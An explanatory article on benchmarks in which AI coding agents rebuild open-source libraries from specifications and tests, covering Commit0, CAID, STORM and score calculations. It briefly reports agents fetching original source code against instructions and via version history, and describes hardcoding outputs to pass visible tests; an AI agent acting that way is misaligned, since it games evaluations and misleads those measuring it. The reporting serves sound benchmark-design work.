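# Rebuilding existing open-source libraries from specifications and tests as tasks for AI agents

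## What it means to have an agent rebuild a known library

Since 2024, several research groups have tested AI coding agents by having them rebuild open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, copy and reuse. These agents are language models equipped to edit files and run programs. The agent receives a description of a project, without the source code, and has to write the software again. A computer then grades the result by running tests, often those the project's own developers wrote. Teams at Cornell University, ByteDance, Peking University, Meta and the research institute Epoch AI, among others, have built benchmarks of this kind, each a fixed set of tasks with one rule for scoring them.

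### A library, its API and its tests

A library is a collection of ready-made code for other programs to use. A programmer who needs to read a file format or draw a chart usually installs a library for it instead of writing the code. Programs use a library through its API (application programming interface), which defines the names of the functions it offers, the inputs each one takes and the results each one returns. Rebuilding a library is a well-defined task because developers can replace all the code behind an API without breaking the programs that use it, as long as the API behaves as before.

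The Python code below holds one function and two tests for it.

```python
def slugify(title):
    """Turn a title into the form used in web addresses."""
    return "-".join(title.lower().split())

def test_joins_words():
    assert slugify("Rebuilding Old Code") == "rebuilding-old-code"

def test_ignores_extra_spaces():
    assert slugify("  Old   Code ") == "old-code"
```

The name `slugify` and its input `title` are part of the API, the sentence in quotation marks is documentation, and the line that starts with `return` computes the result. Each test is a unit test, which calls one small piece of code with a known input and compares the output with the right answer. A project's test suite is the full set of its tests.

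Suppose someone deletes the `return` line and gives the rest to an agent, which writes a version that lowercases the text and replaces every space with a hyphen. This version passes the first test but fails the second, because the stray spaces become hyphens and the output is `--old---code-`. The pass rate, or share of tests passed, is one half. A grader can give partial credit for that, but a stricter grader gives credit only for a full pass, where every test succeeds, so this attempt gets none.

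Neither test in the example contains a question mark or an apostrophe, so a rebuild could also mishandle those and still pass. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Commit0*, the earliest of the rebuilding benchmarks discussed here, that real suites have the same limitation, since code that passes every test may still be wrong in cases that no test covers. Real suites are much larger, though. Among the sixteen smaller libraries in Commit0, they range from 36 tests for portalocker, which locks files, to 5,663 for babel, which adapts software to different languages and countries.

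### The agent, its harness and the sandbox

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent, as Willison (2025) defines it in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The program that runs this loop is called the harness. In the description given by *Inference after coding agents* (2026), the harness sends the model standing instructions, the task and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request, for example to run a command or change lines in a file. The harness carries out the request and sends back the output, which the model uses to make its next request. In the `slugify` case, the test output would show that `--old---code-` does not match `old-code`, and the model would request an edit to the function and another test run.

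The tools can be simple. For its MirrorCode benchmark, Epoch AI gives the model a command line, a text editor, a command that scores the current code on some of the tests, and a command to submit. Many papers say "scaffold" where others say "harness", and *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes that software engineers already used the term "test harness" before generative AI.

The harness affects the score, so a score measures the model and harness together. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that a harness update can change which tools the model has and when the loop stops, even if the model stays the same. In *Zero2Repo*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran four models in two harnesses each. For three of the models, the number of fully rebuilt projects, out of 17, differed by three between harnesses. Each count comes from a single run per project, so some of that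 difference may be luck.

Harnesses for this kind of work normally run inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where the agent can only touch its own files. For most coding tasks, the sandbox is meant to prevent damage. In a rebuild, it also has to keep the agent from obtaining the original library, since its source code is on the public internet and a single command will often install it.

Telling agents not to cheat does not seem to be enough. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave four models open internet access with that instruction. A panel of nine AI judges flagged between 20 and 36 percent of the three stronger models' tasks, mostly because the agent had looked up the source code. The judges disagreed on 40 to 57 percent of those models' tasks, so the true rate is unclear, and the team decided to block internet access entirely. Other benchmarks are less strict.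 Zhao and colleagues block the original repositories (the online folders that hold a project's code) but allow general web searches. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) lets the agent use any tool its harness provides.

### Repairing software and rebuilding it

The best-known benchmark for coding agents tests them on repairing software. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 issues, which are users' bug reports or feature requests, from twelve popular open-source Python projects on GitHub. The agent gets the issue and the complete codebase as it stood at the time, and must change the code so that the relevant tests pass, including tests that check whether older features still work. Much of the difficulty lies in finding which lines to change, because the average codebase has about 438,000 lines and the developers' solutions changed an average of only 32.8, in three functions spread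 over 1.7 files.

Rebuilding a library involves writing a lot of code, with little searching through existing code. Most of the libraries in Commit0 have fewer than 250 public functions, but a few have more than 1,300, and the functions call one another. If `slugify` is wrong, every function that uses it to make a web address is also wrong and fails its tests. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, handle this by having one agent map the dependencies between files and assign each piece of work only after the pieces it depends on are finished. An agent that starts without any files also has to decide on the design. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, a benchmark of 186 whole projects, say the main difficulty is getting the components to work together while meeting many requirements at once.

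Current scores fit the view that rebuilding is harder than repair. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 96.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench problems, and at 75.3 percent on NL2Repo-Bench. The real gap is probably wider, because SWE-bench Verified counts only full passes, while the NL2Repo-Bench score is an average pass rate, which is much more forgiving. The repair tasks are also small, and most of those in SWE-bench Verified would take a human engineer less than an hour, according to Epoch AI. Models have improved quickly on harder repair benchmarks too. OpenAI reports that the best models went from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months on SWE-bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks.

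Large tasks normally take a lot of work to grade, because someone has to write tests for everything the software should do. The developers of an existing library have already written these tests, and the original code shows that it is possible to pass them all. Zhao and colleagues accepted only libraries whose tests run more than 90 percent of the code.

Developers wrote the borrowed tests to maintain one particular codebase, and Ding and colleagues object that such tests may call private helper functions that a correct rebuild has no reason to contain. They therefore wrote new tests for every project, which check only what a user of the software could observe. Another way to avoid the problem is to run the original software on many inputs, record the outputs and require the same outputs from the rebuild. *RepoZero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), ProgramBench and MirrorCode all grade this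 way.

### Where the benchmarks differ

Four choices separate one benchmark from the next, and they change what a score means.

The benchmarks differ in what they give the agent to start with. Every agent gets some form of specification, a written description of what the software must do. In Commit0 it also gets a skeleton, the original source files with the function bodies removed and the names kept. A skeleton reveals much of the design, and *NL2Repo-Bench* criticises it for turning construction into filling in blanks. In NL2Repo-Bench, the agent starts from an empty folder, although the specification still describes the expected directory structure and each function. ProgramBench and MirrorCode instead provide a working copy of the program, which the agent can run on any input but cannot read. When the documentation is vague about a case, the agent can run the program on it and check the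 output.

Benchmarks also differ in which tests the agent may run while it works. Visible tests help the agent find what is still broken, but they also let it pass without solving the general problem. An agent that can see both `slugify` tests could write a function that checks for those two titles and returns the expected answers, without handling any other title correctly. Epoch AI holds back about a third of MirrorCode's tests for this reason. Hiding tests prevents this shortcut, but the agent loses their feedback and has to write its own tests.

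A rebuild can be scored by the share of tests it passes or by whether it passes all of them. Ding and colleagues argue for requiring a full pass because one missing feature can make software useless, and because a percentage partly reflects how finely the testers happened to divide up the behavior. Both points seem right, but under this rule a rebuild that passes 387 of 388 tests, as one did in Zero2Repo, scores the same as an empty folder.

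The last choice is the programming language. The agent can use the language of the original library, but Zhang and colleagues require a different one so that the agent cannot simply reproduce memorized code.

| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | Tests it can see | Main score | Language of the rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | Specification and skeleton | All | Pass rate | Python, as in the original |
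| NL2Repo-Bench | Specification and empty folder | None | Pass rate | Python, as in the original |
| RepoZero | API specification | Four examples | Full pass | JavaScript for Python originals, Rust for C and C++ |
| Zero2Repo | Requirements, list of interfaces and empty folder | None | Full pass | Same as the original |
| ProgramBench | Runnable program and documentation | None | Full pass | Agent's choice |
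| MirrorCode | Runnable program and documentation | About two thirds | Full pass | Assigned, from six languages |

The papers do not use these words consistently. In both *RepoZero* and *Zero2Repo*, "pass rate" means the share of tasks with a full pass. A full pass is also a bigger achievement in some benchmarks than in others. Passing a RepoZero task depends on one test script, which makes at most 20 calls to the library and is run on a range of inputs, while the median ProgramBench task has 770 separate tests.

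### Measured progress and remembered code

A large test suite can measure small improvements. An agent that moves from 300 passing tests to 340 has made progress, even if the library is far from finished. Measuring such progress is useful for comparing agents, and possibly for training them through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

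Models have probably trained on these libraries already, because developers train language models on large amounts of public code, much of it from GitHub. Contamination is the presence of the original software's code or tests in that training data. It can lead to recall, in which the model reproduces the code or its logic from training instead of working it out from the specification and tests. Contamination does not guarantee recall, since a model can train on a file and retain almost nothing of it. Recall also varies in degree. A model might repeat a function word for word, or it might remember only how the original developers divided up the problem, which is already a large part of the work.

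Memorization has already affected repair benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called that benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that three models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 and its own GPT-5.2) could reproduce some of the developers' fixes from memory. Jimenez and colleagues proposed at least a partial remedy when they introduced SWE-bench, which was to keep adding issues newer than the model's training data. That remedy isn't available when the task is to rebuild a library that has been popular for ten years.

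A model can still recall code it learned in training when a sandbox cuts off its internet access, and changing names does little to prevent this. Yang, Shi and colleagues replaced the names of projects and authors in their tasks, but acknowledge that a model may still recognize the project and recall its code. They chose their first eleven projects because models had very likely seen them. Epoch AI likewise warns on its *MirrorCode* page that models have probably seen the original programs in training.

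The library's original tests measure an agent's progress in detail, but the original code is probably in the model's training data. It is therefore unclear how much of a good score comes from the ability to build software from a description and how much from having seen the code before. Recall isn't necessarily cheating, since a human programmer who had read the library's source would draw on it too. But the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to predict how an agent will do on software that nobody has written yet.

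## Commit0: refilling 54 emptied Python libraries

For Commit0, Zhao and colleagues took 54 working Python libraries, removed the code inside their functions and asked agents to write it back. The group, from Cornell University and the AI company Cohere, released the benchmark in late 2024 and presented it the next year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. A commit is a saved snapshot of a project, and commit 0 is the skeleton the agent starts from.

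The group wanted a task that most human experts couldn't do but a computer could still check. They point out that a large library can take hundreds of engineers years to build, but anyone can run its tests. This comparison somewhat overstates the task's difficulty, because those engineers also had to decide what the library should do and how to organize it, while a Commit0 agent starts with most of those decisions already made.

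### How a library becomes a task

The candidates were well-known libraries and the most downloaded packages on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software. To qualify, a library had to be more than 95 percent Python and could not just wrap code in another language. It needed a documentation website with a user guide and a reference that gave the type of every input and output. Its tests had to cover over 90 percent of the code and finish within 30 minutes on a single processor, and few could depend on graphics chips.

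Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, hosts the resulting collection, which includes flask for building websites, networkx for analyzing networks and seaborn for drawing charts. Rules like these select popular projects, so models have likely seen the original code in training. But Zhao and colleagues compared some of the generated code with the originals and concluded that memorization was not a major factor.

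A script empties each library by first parsing its source files into abstract syntax trees. These represent code as nested parts (a file contains functions, a function contains instructions), so the script can change one part without disturbing the rest. It replaces the body of every public function with `pass`, Python's instruction for doing nothing, and deletes the private functions, which are meant only for the library's internal use. Then it turns the trees back into code.

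Python does not enforce the difference between public and private functions, so the script needs a rule of thumb. It treats a function as public if it has a docstring, the short description in quotation marks under the function's name. Here is what would happen to the `slugify` function from the introduction if its developers had moved part of the work into a helper:

```python
# Before
def split_words(text):
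    return text.lower().split()

def slugify(title):
    """Turn a title into the form used in web addresses."""
    return "-".join(split_words(title))

# After
def slugify(title):
    """Turn a title into the form used in web addresses."""
    pass
```

The agent can see that it has to write `slugify`, but it sees no sign that `split_words` existed. It can write its own helper or do without one.

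The docstring rule leads to mistakes. In simpy, a simulation library, the script kept the function `_desc` because it has a docstring, although its leading underscore marks it as private by convention. The opposite mistake, which matters more, occurred in portalocker, a file-locking library, where the script removed the two central functions, `lock` and `unlock`. Another file still refers to `lock`, so the agent has to work out from that reference, or from the errors it causes, that the function should exist.

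A program creates each specification by starting at the library's main documentation page, following all the internal links and saving everything as a PDF. The PDF preserves figures, which matter for a library like seaborn, whose documentation shows what the charts should look like. The shortest specification has over 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), most have fewer than 50,000, and the longest has about 300,000. Many were too long for the models of 2024 to process at once.

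To make the tests run the same way on every machine, each entry in the dataset specifies one version of the library and one of Python, and lists the commands that install everything else. Tinydb, a small database, needs little more than some testing tools. Babel needs a script that downloads its language data, moviepy needs separate video and image software, and fabric, which runs commands on remote computers, needs a running login server. For each library, Zhao and colleagues prepared a Docker image, a ready-made, isolated environment with all of this installed.

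After the agent finishes, the grader copies its last commit into a clean repository and runs the test suite. The only score is the pass rate on these tests, which the agent could also run while it worked. Agents were blocked from the original GitHub repositories, but they could still retrieve the original code from the starter repository's version history. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) describes the fix that stopped this.

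### Feedback while the agent works

A test run gives the agent an error message for each failure and the chain of function calls that led to the failure. The agent can run one test or all of them, any number of times.

It can also ask for static analysis, which inspects code without running it. A linter checks for style problems and likely mistakes, such as a name that the code uses but never defines. A type checker looks for values of the wrong kind, such as text where a function needs a number. Zhao and colleagues use the same linter settings for every library, regardless of the conventions its developers followed.

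Finally, coverage reports list the lines of code that a test ran. If a test passes in one run and fails in another, comparing the two reports can narrow down where the fault is.

### SDE-I, a simple agent for the benchmark

To see how hard the benchmark was, the group built a prototype agent called SDE-I on top of Aider, an open-source coding tool. SDE-I has less freedom than most current agents because its harness runs three stages in a fixed order, and the model writes and revises code when the harness prompts it. SDE-I does not use the coverage reports.

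The first stage drafts the whole library one file at a time, because an entire library is often too long for one prompt and working on smaller pieces gave worse results. On the smaller libraries, the average pass rate was 17.8 percent when SDE-I wrote whole files and 12.4 percent when it filled in one `pass` at a time. Portalocker helps explain the difference. After the emptying, the only `pass` in its main file belonged to a class that needed no code, so the agent filling in one `pass` at a time stopped without changing anything, and the missing `lock` made the entire test suite fail. When SDE-I asked for the complete file, the model inferred that it needed locking functions and wrote versions for both Windows and Unix-like systems.

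SDE-I orders the files by their import statements, which name the other files each one uses. It builds a graph of these links and sorts it topologically, so that every file comes after the files it imports. If files import each other in a circle, SDE-I drops one of the links at random. The prompt for each file contains the full text of the files it imports, including whatever the model has already written there. SDE-I does not run the code at this stage, but it instructs the model not to rename existing functions, because the tests call them by name.

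In the second stage, SDE-I runs the static analysis tools, adds the problems they report to the prompt and has the model revise the code. SDE-I repeats this until the tools report no more problems or it reaches a limit.

The third stage does the same with test failures. SDE-I runs one test file at a time because the error messages from a full suite could overflow the prompt, and developers usually group tests for related features in the same file. The software Zhao and colleagues distribute allows three rounds of revision by default.

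### The scores in 2024

Most of the experiments used "Commit0 lite", the 16 libraries with fewer functions to write, because running the full set was expensive. Zhao and colleagues reported these average pass rates after each stage, with the cost they gave for the last one:

| Model | Draft | After static analysis | After test feedback | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.80% | 18.79% | 29.30% | $99 |
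| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.55% | 11.61% | 25.43% | $26 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 17.34% | not run | 21.46% | $913 |
| Codestral | 6.34% | 6.34% | 7.41% | $2 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 8.08% | 1.76% | 4.95% | $29 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 7.10% | 1.83% | 2.49% | $25 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 6.03% | 0.23% | 0.37% | $3 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at every stage, and no model rebuilt a complete library. Every model scored higher after test feedback than at the stage before. Static analysis, meant as an inexpensive way to catch errors before running the tests, had surprising results. It raised Claude's score by one percentage point, lowered DeepSeek's by five, and erased most of the Llama models' scores. Zhao and colleagues explain that the weaker models struggled to fix the reported problems and often introduced new errors while trying. The Llama models never made up the loss, so they would have scored higher, at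 lower cost, if SDE-I had stopped after the first draft.

Scores on all 54 libraries were much lower. Claude's draft scored 6.12 percent, and the group did not pay to run its later stages. After all three stages, DeepSeek scored 4.93 percent and GPT-4o-mini scored 4.24 percent.

The group also tried OpenHands, an open-source agent that had the best results on SWE-bench at the time. They gave it the list of tests and the commands for testing and static analysis, and it scored 42.95 percent on the 16 lite libraries and 15.25 percent on all 54. On tinydb it passed 174 of 201 tests, where SDE-I had passed 64. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to better debugging, since SDE-I often repeated failed fixes while OpenHands tried something else. The lite result is better evidence for this than the full-set result, because the nine-point gain they report on the full set compares a finished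 OpenHands run with Claude's first draft, which had received no feedback.

These figures are for models that their developers have long since replaced. A single agent using the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 53.1 percent on the lite libraries in tests by Geng and Neubig.

### Gains and losses in individual libraries

The results for single libraries are much less consistent than the averages. Between Claude's first draft and its final version, six of the 16 lite libraries gained passing tests, three lost some, and seven had no change in number. Five libraries finished with no passing tests. The best final result was for deprecated, a library for marking outdated functions, which went from 73 to 80 to 151 passing tests out of 171.

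The model's results on Cookiecutter, which creates new software projects from templates, instead got worse at each stage. The draft passed 108 of the library's 367 tests, and the version after static analysis passed 102. The version after test feedback passed only 16, even though the feedback listed exactly what was broken.

Zhao and colleagues give an example from this library in which static analysis made the code worse. A function called `work_in`, which temporarily switches a program to another folder, already passed both of its tests. The linter reported only that the function lacked a type annotation, a label stating what kind of value it returns. The model added one and also changed `yield` to `yield None`, after which both tests failed.

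In Python, a bare `yield` already produces `None`, so the old line and the new one do the same thing. The `yield None` that Zhao and colleagues blame therefore doesn't explain the error. Python gives the error message in their example when a function of this type contains no `yield` and returns nothing, which suggests that something else went wrong in the revision. Whatever the cause, the model broke a working function while trying to resolve a complaint about labeling.

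The paper's example of useful test feedback is simpy, which went from 17 to 94 passing tests out of 140 in the last stage. The draft used an attribute called `_callback` that some of the simulated events did not have, and Python's error message listed `callbacks` as a possible correction. The model's repair checks whether the event has `_callback`, then `callbacks`, then whether it belongs to a certain class, and catches any error raised in the process. Two failing tests then passed. Most reviewers would probably still send the code back, because it relies on a series of guesses about what an event might contain, which the library's author would have known.

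### Two ways to average the same results

Because the libraries differ so much in size, the overall score depends heavily on how one adds them up. Commit0 calculates a pass rate for each library and then averages the rates. These are Claude's final results on the 16 lite libraries:

| Library | Tests passed | Total tests | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| deprecated | 151 | 171 | 88.3% |
| cachetools | 179 | 215 | 83.3% |
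| simpy | 94 | 140 | 67.1% |
| pyjwt | 128 | 259 | 49.4% |
| portalocker | 15 | 36 | 41.7% |
| marshmallow | 456 | 1,229 | 37.1% |
| tinydb | 64 | 201 | 31.8% |
| imapclient | 31 | 267 | 11.6% |
| cookiecutter | 16 | 367 | 4.4% |
| wcwidth | 1 | 38 | 2.6% |
| chardet | 3 | 376 | 0.8% |
| babel | 0 | 5,663 | 0% |
| jinja | 0 | 851 | 0% |
| minitorch | 0 | 230 | 0% |
| parsel | 0 | 206 | 0% |
| voluptuous | 0 | 149 | 0% |

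The last column averages 26.1 percent. Pooling all the tests instead gives 1,138 passes out of 10,398, or 10.9 percent. Babel accounts for most of the difference, since it has more than half of all the tests and Claude passed none of them. Without babel, the pooled pass rate is 24.0 percent.

Averaging by library seems more sensible, because the number of tests in a project depends a lot on its developers' habits. But it gives small libraries a great deal of influence. One more passing test in portalocker raises the average as much as 157 more in babel. And 26 percent is not typical of the libraries either, since half were below 5 percent and the median was about 8 percent.

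Neither calculation gives the 29.3 percent in the group's summary of the same run. The introduction to their December 2024 paper gives 26 percent, which agrees with the library figures. The higher figure may come from a misprint. The averaging method does not explain it, because the library figures for the first draft average exactly 17.80 percent, as in the summary. The paper names parsel, a library for extracting data from web pages, as one of the three that gained most from test feedback, but its detailed results show parsel dropping from 10 passing tests to none. If parsel had passed 104 of its 206 tests, the average would be 29.3 percent. That is a guess, but it would resolve both inconsistencies. The pooled figure would still be only about 12 percent.

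OpenHands leads SDE-I on the lite libraries by 13.65 points if SDE-I's correct score is 29.3, and by nearly 17 if it is 26.1.

### What helped the first draft and what did not

Zhao and colleagues also varied the first stage one element at a time, and some of the results surprised them. Adding the first 10,000 tokens of the specification to the prompt lowered the score, as did adding the test files. They suspected that the score fell because most of this text was irrelevant to the file the model was writing. To check, they divided the specification into 1,000-token chunks and used BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, to pick the ten most relevant. The prompt was the same length, but the score was higher than with the first 10,000 tokens, which supports their explanation.

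Since this experiment added the specification, the standard draft presumably did without it. The group's description of the prompt mentions text from the specification, but their software package omits it by default. The main 2024 scores may therefore mostly reflect how well models could complete functions from their names, docstrings and surrounding code, rather than how well they could build from documentation.

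*The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026), a study of five Python libraries, criticizes Commit0 for treating the requirements document as a fixed input without examining how different types of instruction affect the cost or quality of the result. The criticism is mostly fair. Commit0's BM25 experiment did vary which passages the model received, but it chose them by matching keywords, so it doesn't show whether, for example, worked examples help more than lists of inputs and outputs.

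Surprisingly, filling in the files in random order gave an average score of 22 percent, while following the dependency order gave 17. Zhao and colleagues found that the dependency order spread errors from one file to the next, because each new prompt contained the finished drafts of the files that the current file imports, and many of those drafts were wrong. In a random order, more of the imported files are still empty, so the model sees only their names and docstrings. Leaving the imported files out of the prompt altogether lowered the score. The model apparently benefits from knowing what the other files provide, but wrong code in those files hurts its results more than missing code does.

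The explanation is plausible, but the five-point difference is weaker evidence than it looks. The average covers only 16 libraries, so a single one going from 0 to 80 percent could produce it, and the group gives just one figure for each setting. The result also doesn't mean that dependency order is a bad idea in general. Geng and Neubig keep it in their later system, where each agent has to test its code before the others build on it, so fewer errors should get passed along.

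SDE-I's scores rose as it used more computation in two experiments. In one, it drafted each file one, three or ten times and kept the version that passed the most tests. In the other, it went through one, three or ten rounds of test feedback. Some of the gain may not reflect better software, because the tests used for selection and feedback also determined the score, and Commit0 has no hidden tests to check for this.

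### Limits of the benchmark

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that results on Python may not carry over to other languages, and that few real projects begin with complete documentation and a full set of tests, since both tend to be unfinished or changing while programmers work. They defend the setup as similar to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code. The resemblance is loose, because these programmers usually add a few tests at a time, while a Commit0 agent gets a suite that reflects years of bug reports.

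Besides the errors that tests miss, they are also concerned that a pass rate doesn't measure whether the code is readable or maintainable, so the simpy repair, with its chain of guesses, counts as much as a clean one.

In their ProgramBench paper, Yang and colleagues object that Commit0 and its successors never test software design, by which they mean choosing the abstractions, dividing the work among modules and deciding how the parts communicate. This is slightly overstated for Commit0, where the skeleton settles most of the design but an agent still has to devise its own replacements for the deleted private functions. In portalocker, the agent also has to discover that the central functions are missing.

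## Later agents and teams of agents on the Commit0 libraries

Zhao and colleagues gave each library to one agent at a time. In 2026, several groups used the same libraries to test whether a team of agents does better, and the makers of OpenHands included the libraries in a public ranking of models. Scores rose a great deal, partly because of how the groups calculated them.

### How CAID divides a library

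Geng and Neubig, at Carnegie Mellon University, published a study of agent teams in March 2026. Their method, Centralized Asynchronous Isolated Delegation (CAID), copies how human programmers share a codebase. One agent acts as manager, and up to four others, called engineers, write the code. All run on the same model.

The manager first follows the skeleton's import statements to see which files depend on which, and checks which files the tests use. It is told not to fill in existing functions, but it adds an empty version of any function that the tests need and the skeleton lacks, such as `lock` in portalocker.

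The manager then divides the work into as many groups as it has engineers, by file where possible. Files that import each other in a circle go to the same engineer. The manager splits a file between engineers only if it has an unusually large number of empty functions. It assigns each piece only after merging the pieces that piece depends on. Each assignment follows a fixed format that names the file and the functions and explains what the functions should do.

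Each engineer works in its own git worktree, a separate copy of the project's files on its own branch, so engineers can't overwrite each other's edits. Before committing, an engineer has to run the tests that involve its files and fix any failures. The manager then merges the commit into the main branch. If the commit conflicts with something merged earlier, the engineer has to fetch the latest main branch, resolve the conflict and submit again. Engineers that finish early can get another file while the rest are still working.

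### Results by library

Geng and Neubig compared a team of four engineers with a single agent on the 16 lite libraries. The team raised the average pass rate from 53.1 to 59.1 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 42.3 to 57.0 with MiniMax 2.5, and from 42.9 to 46.5 with GLM 4.7. The GLM gain could easily be chance (p = 0.095). These are the Claude results, with the libraries that gained most at the top:

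| Library | Single agent | Time | Cost | Team | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| portalocker | 79.0% | 20 min | $1.7 | 100% | 35 min | $7.4 |
| marshmallow | 23.1% | 10 min | $2.0 | 43.8% | 33 min | $11.0 |
| minitorch | 17.4% | 11 min | $2.0 | 34.4% | 24 min | $8.7 |
| simpy | 77.9% | 12 min | $2.1 | 92.1% | 40 min | $10.7 |
| imapclient | 28.8% | 10 min | $1.9 | 42.3% | 24 min | $9.1 |
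| cookiecutter | 35.1% | 10 min | $1.9 | 40.2% | 21 min | $7.0 |
| jinja | 0% | 11 min | $1.7 | 5.1% | 25 min | $10.0 |
| tinydb | 91.0% | 14 min | $2.5 | 94.0% | 29 min | $7.1 |
| babel | 0% | 16 min | $1.3 | 1.5% | 29 min | $14.0 |
| pyjwt | 61.0% | 12 min | $2.4 | 62.2% | 25 min | $8.0 |
| cachetools | 100% | 5 min | $1.0 | 100% | 14 min | $3.3 |
| deprecated | 100% | 7 min | $1.0 | 100% | 20 min | $4.2 |
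| wcwidth | 100% | 11 min | $1.7 | 100% | 27 min | $5.5 |
| voluptuous | 56.4% | 12 min | $2.5 | 55.7% | 30 min | $9.2 |
| parsel | 73.8% | 13 min | $2.2 | 72.3% | 27 min | $7.3 |
| chardet | 6.4% | 10 min | $2.3 | 2.4% | 19 min | $7.5 |

The first five libraries account for 90 percent of the total gain. The single agent had already passed every test on cachetools, deprecated and wcwidth, so the team could only add cost. Babel and jinja stayed near zero even though the team spent about $24 on them, compared with $3 for the single agent.

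The team was also slower on every library, and took more than twice as long on average. The engineers write code at the same time, but the manager has to merge their work one commit at a time, and each commit waits for its tests.

A team also does more work in total. The single agent had a limit of 100 steps and reached it on half of the libraries, while the team averaged 313 steps. To test whether the limit explained the difference in scores, Geng and Neubig allowed the single agent 200 steps. Its scores barely changed, and with MiniMax they fell. This is decent evidence that a longer run alone doesn't produce the gain, although 200 steps is well short of 313.

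With Claude, CAID added 6 points at just over four times the cost. Gains were similar on other rebuilding benchmarks. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) let an agent delegate work to helpers on randomly chosen tasks from NL2Repo-Bench and ProgramBench. This added about 1 to 5 percentage points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost, and a single agent with the same budget did at least as well.

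### What makes a library divide well

On Simpy, a simulation library, the manager divided the work well among four engineers. Each had its own files, and the team passed 92.1 percent of the tests. With eight engineers, the manager gave several of them different functions in `events.py`, their changes competed, and the pass rate fell to 44.3 percent. Across the 16 libraries, four engineers did better than two or eight.

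The manager also has to identify which files matter most. In minitorch, a small library for teaching how neural networks work, much of the code relies on `autodiff.py`, which calculates derivatives. Geng and Neubig describe two CAID runs on minitorch. In one, the manager assigned `autodiff.py` to an engineer, and the team scored 34.3 percent. In the other, the manager never assigned the file, and the team scored 8.7 percent, about half the single agent's score.

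The minitorch figure in the main table matches the better of those two runs. With the worse one, the team's average would be 57.5 percent instead of 59.1, so a single unlucky assignment would remove about a quarter of the gain.

Jinja, which fills in templates for web pages, is probably hard to divide for a different reason. Most of its tests run a template through several stages, so an engineer can write one stage correctly and still see almost every test fail.

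Separate worktrees seem to help, but they explain only part of the six-point gain. When Geng and Neubig had Claude's engineers share one folder, with instructions to stay out of each other's files, the average was 56.1 percent. Half of the gain therefore came from having a manager divide the work.

### STORM and the score of 88

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) reported scores of about 88 on the lite libraries. Its system, STORM, keeps the manager and the engineers but drops the worktrees, because conflicts that appear only at the merge take a lot of work to repair. All engineers edit the same files. STORM records which version of each file an engineer has read, and when the engineer tries to save an edit, it checks whether anyone has changed any of those files since. If so, STORM rejects the edit and returns the current contents, and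 the engineer tries again. Engineers also write a short comment above each block of code, giving their name and the block's purpose.

Liu and colleagues compared STORM with a single agent and with a worktree team modeled on CAID, using four engineers in each team. The average pass rates were:

| Model | Single agent | Worktree team | STORM | Single agent and STORM combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
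| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% | 87.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% | 88.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% | 77.7% |

The 88 comes from the last column, where a test counts as passed if either the single agent's rebuild or STORM's passed it. No single set of rebuilds scored 88 there. With Qwen, picking the better of the two rebuilds of each library would give 85.6 percent.

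Individual libraries also strongly affect these numbers. Nearly all of Claude's difference between 82.5 and 87.6 comes from chardet, which guesses the encoding of a text file. The single agent passed 99.7 percent of chardet's tests and STORM passed 22.1 percent. Qwen's 88.2 depends on jinja, where the single agent reached 98.8 percent in six minutes for $0.60 and STORM scored zero. Without that run, the combined score would be about 82, and STORM would have slightly beaten the single agent. Six minutes is fast enough that the agent may have found or remembered the original code.

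The newer model explains much of the rise from CAID's 59 percent to STORM's 88 percent with Claude, since a single agent scored 53.1 percent with Sonnet 4.5 and 66.4 percent with Sonnet 4.6. STORM raised that 66.4 percent to 82.5, and combining the two rebuilds added the last five points.

The contribution of the conflict checks is less clear. With the other two models, STORM did worse than a single agent. When Liu and colleagues removed the comments and kept the checks, Claude's score fell to 70.9 percent, only 4.5 points above the single agent. Either short comments help a great deal, or results vary so much between runs that a 12-point difference means little. The worktree team also did worse than the single agent with all three models, the opposite of what Geng and Neubig found.

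STORM with Claude and up to eight engineers scored 87.1 percent, the best result for actual rebuilds. It had scored 71.3 percent with two engineers and about 83 percent with four. The extra engineers helped most on the largest libraries. Going from four to eight raised babel from 20.2 to 57.5 percent and jinja from 47.7 to 66.5 percent. The run with up to eight engineers cost $429 for the 16 libraries, compared with $66 for the single agent.

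### The OpenHands Index and "greenfield" development

OpenHands (2026) launched an index in January that ranks language models on five kinds of software work, using the same harness throughout. Commit0 supplies the score for "greenfield development", programmers' term for a new project that doesn't have to fit in with existing code. The launch post describes this category as creating applications from scratch.

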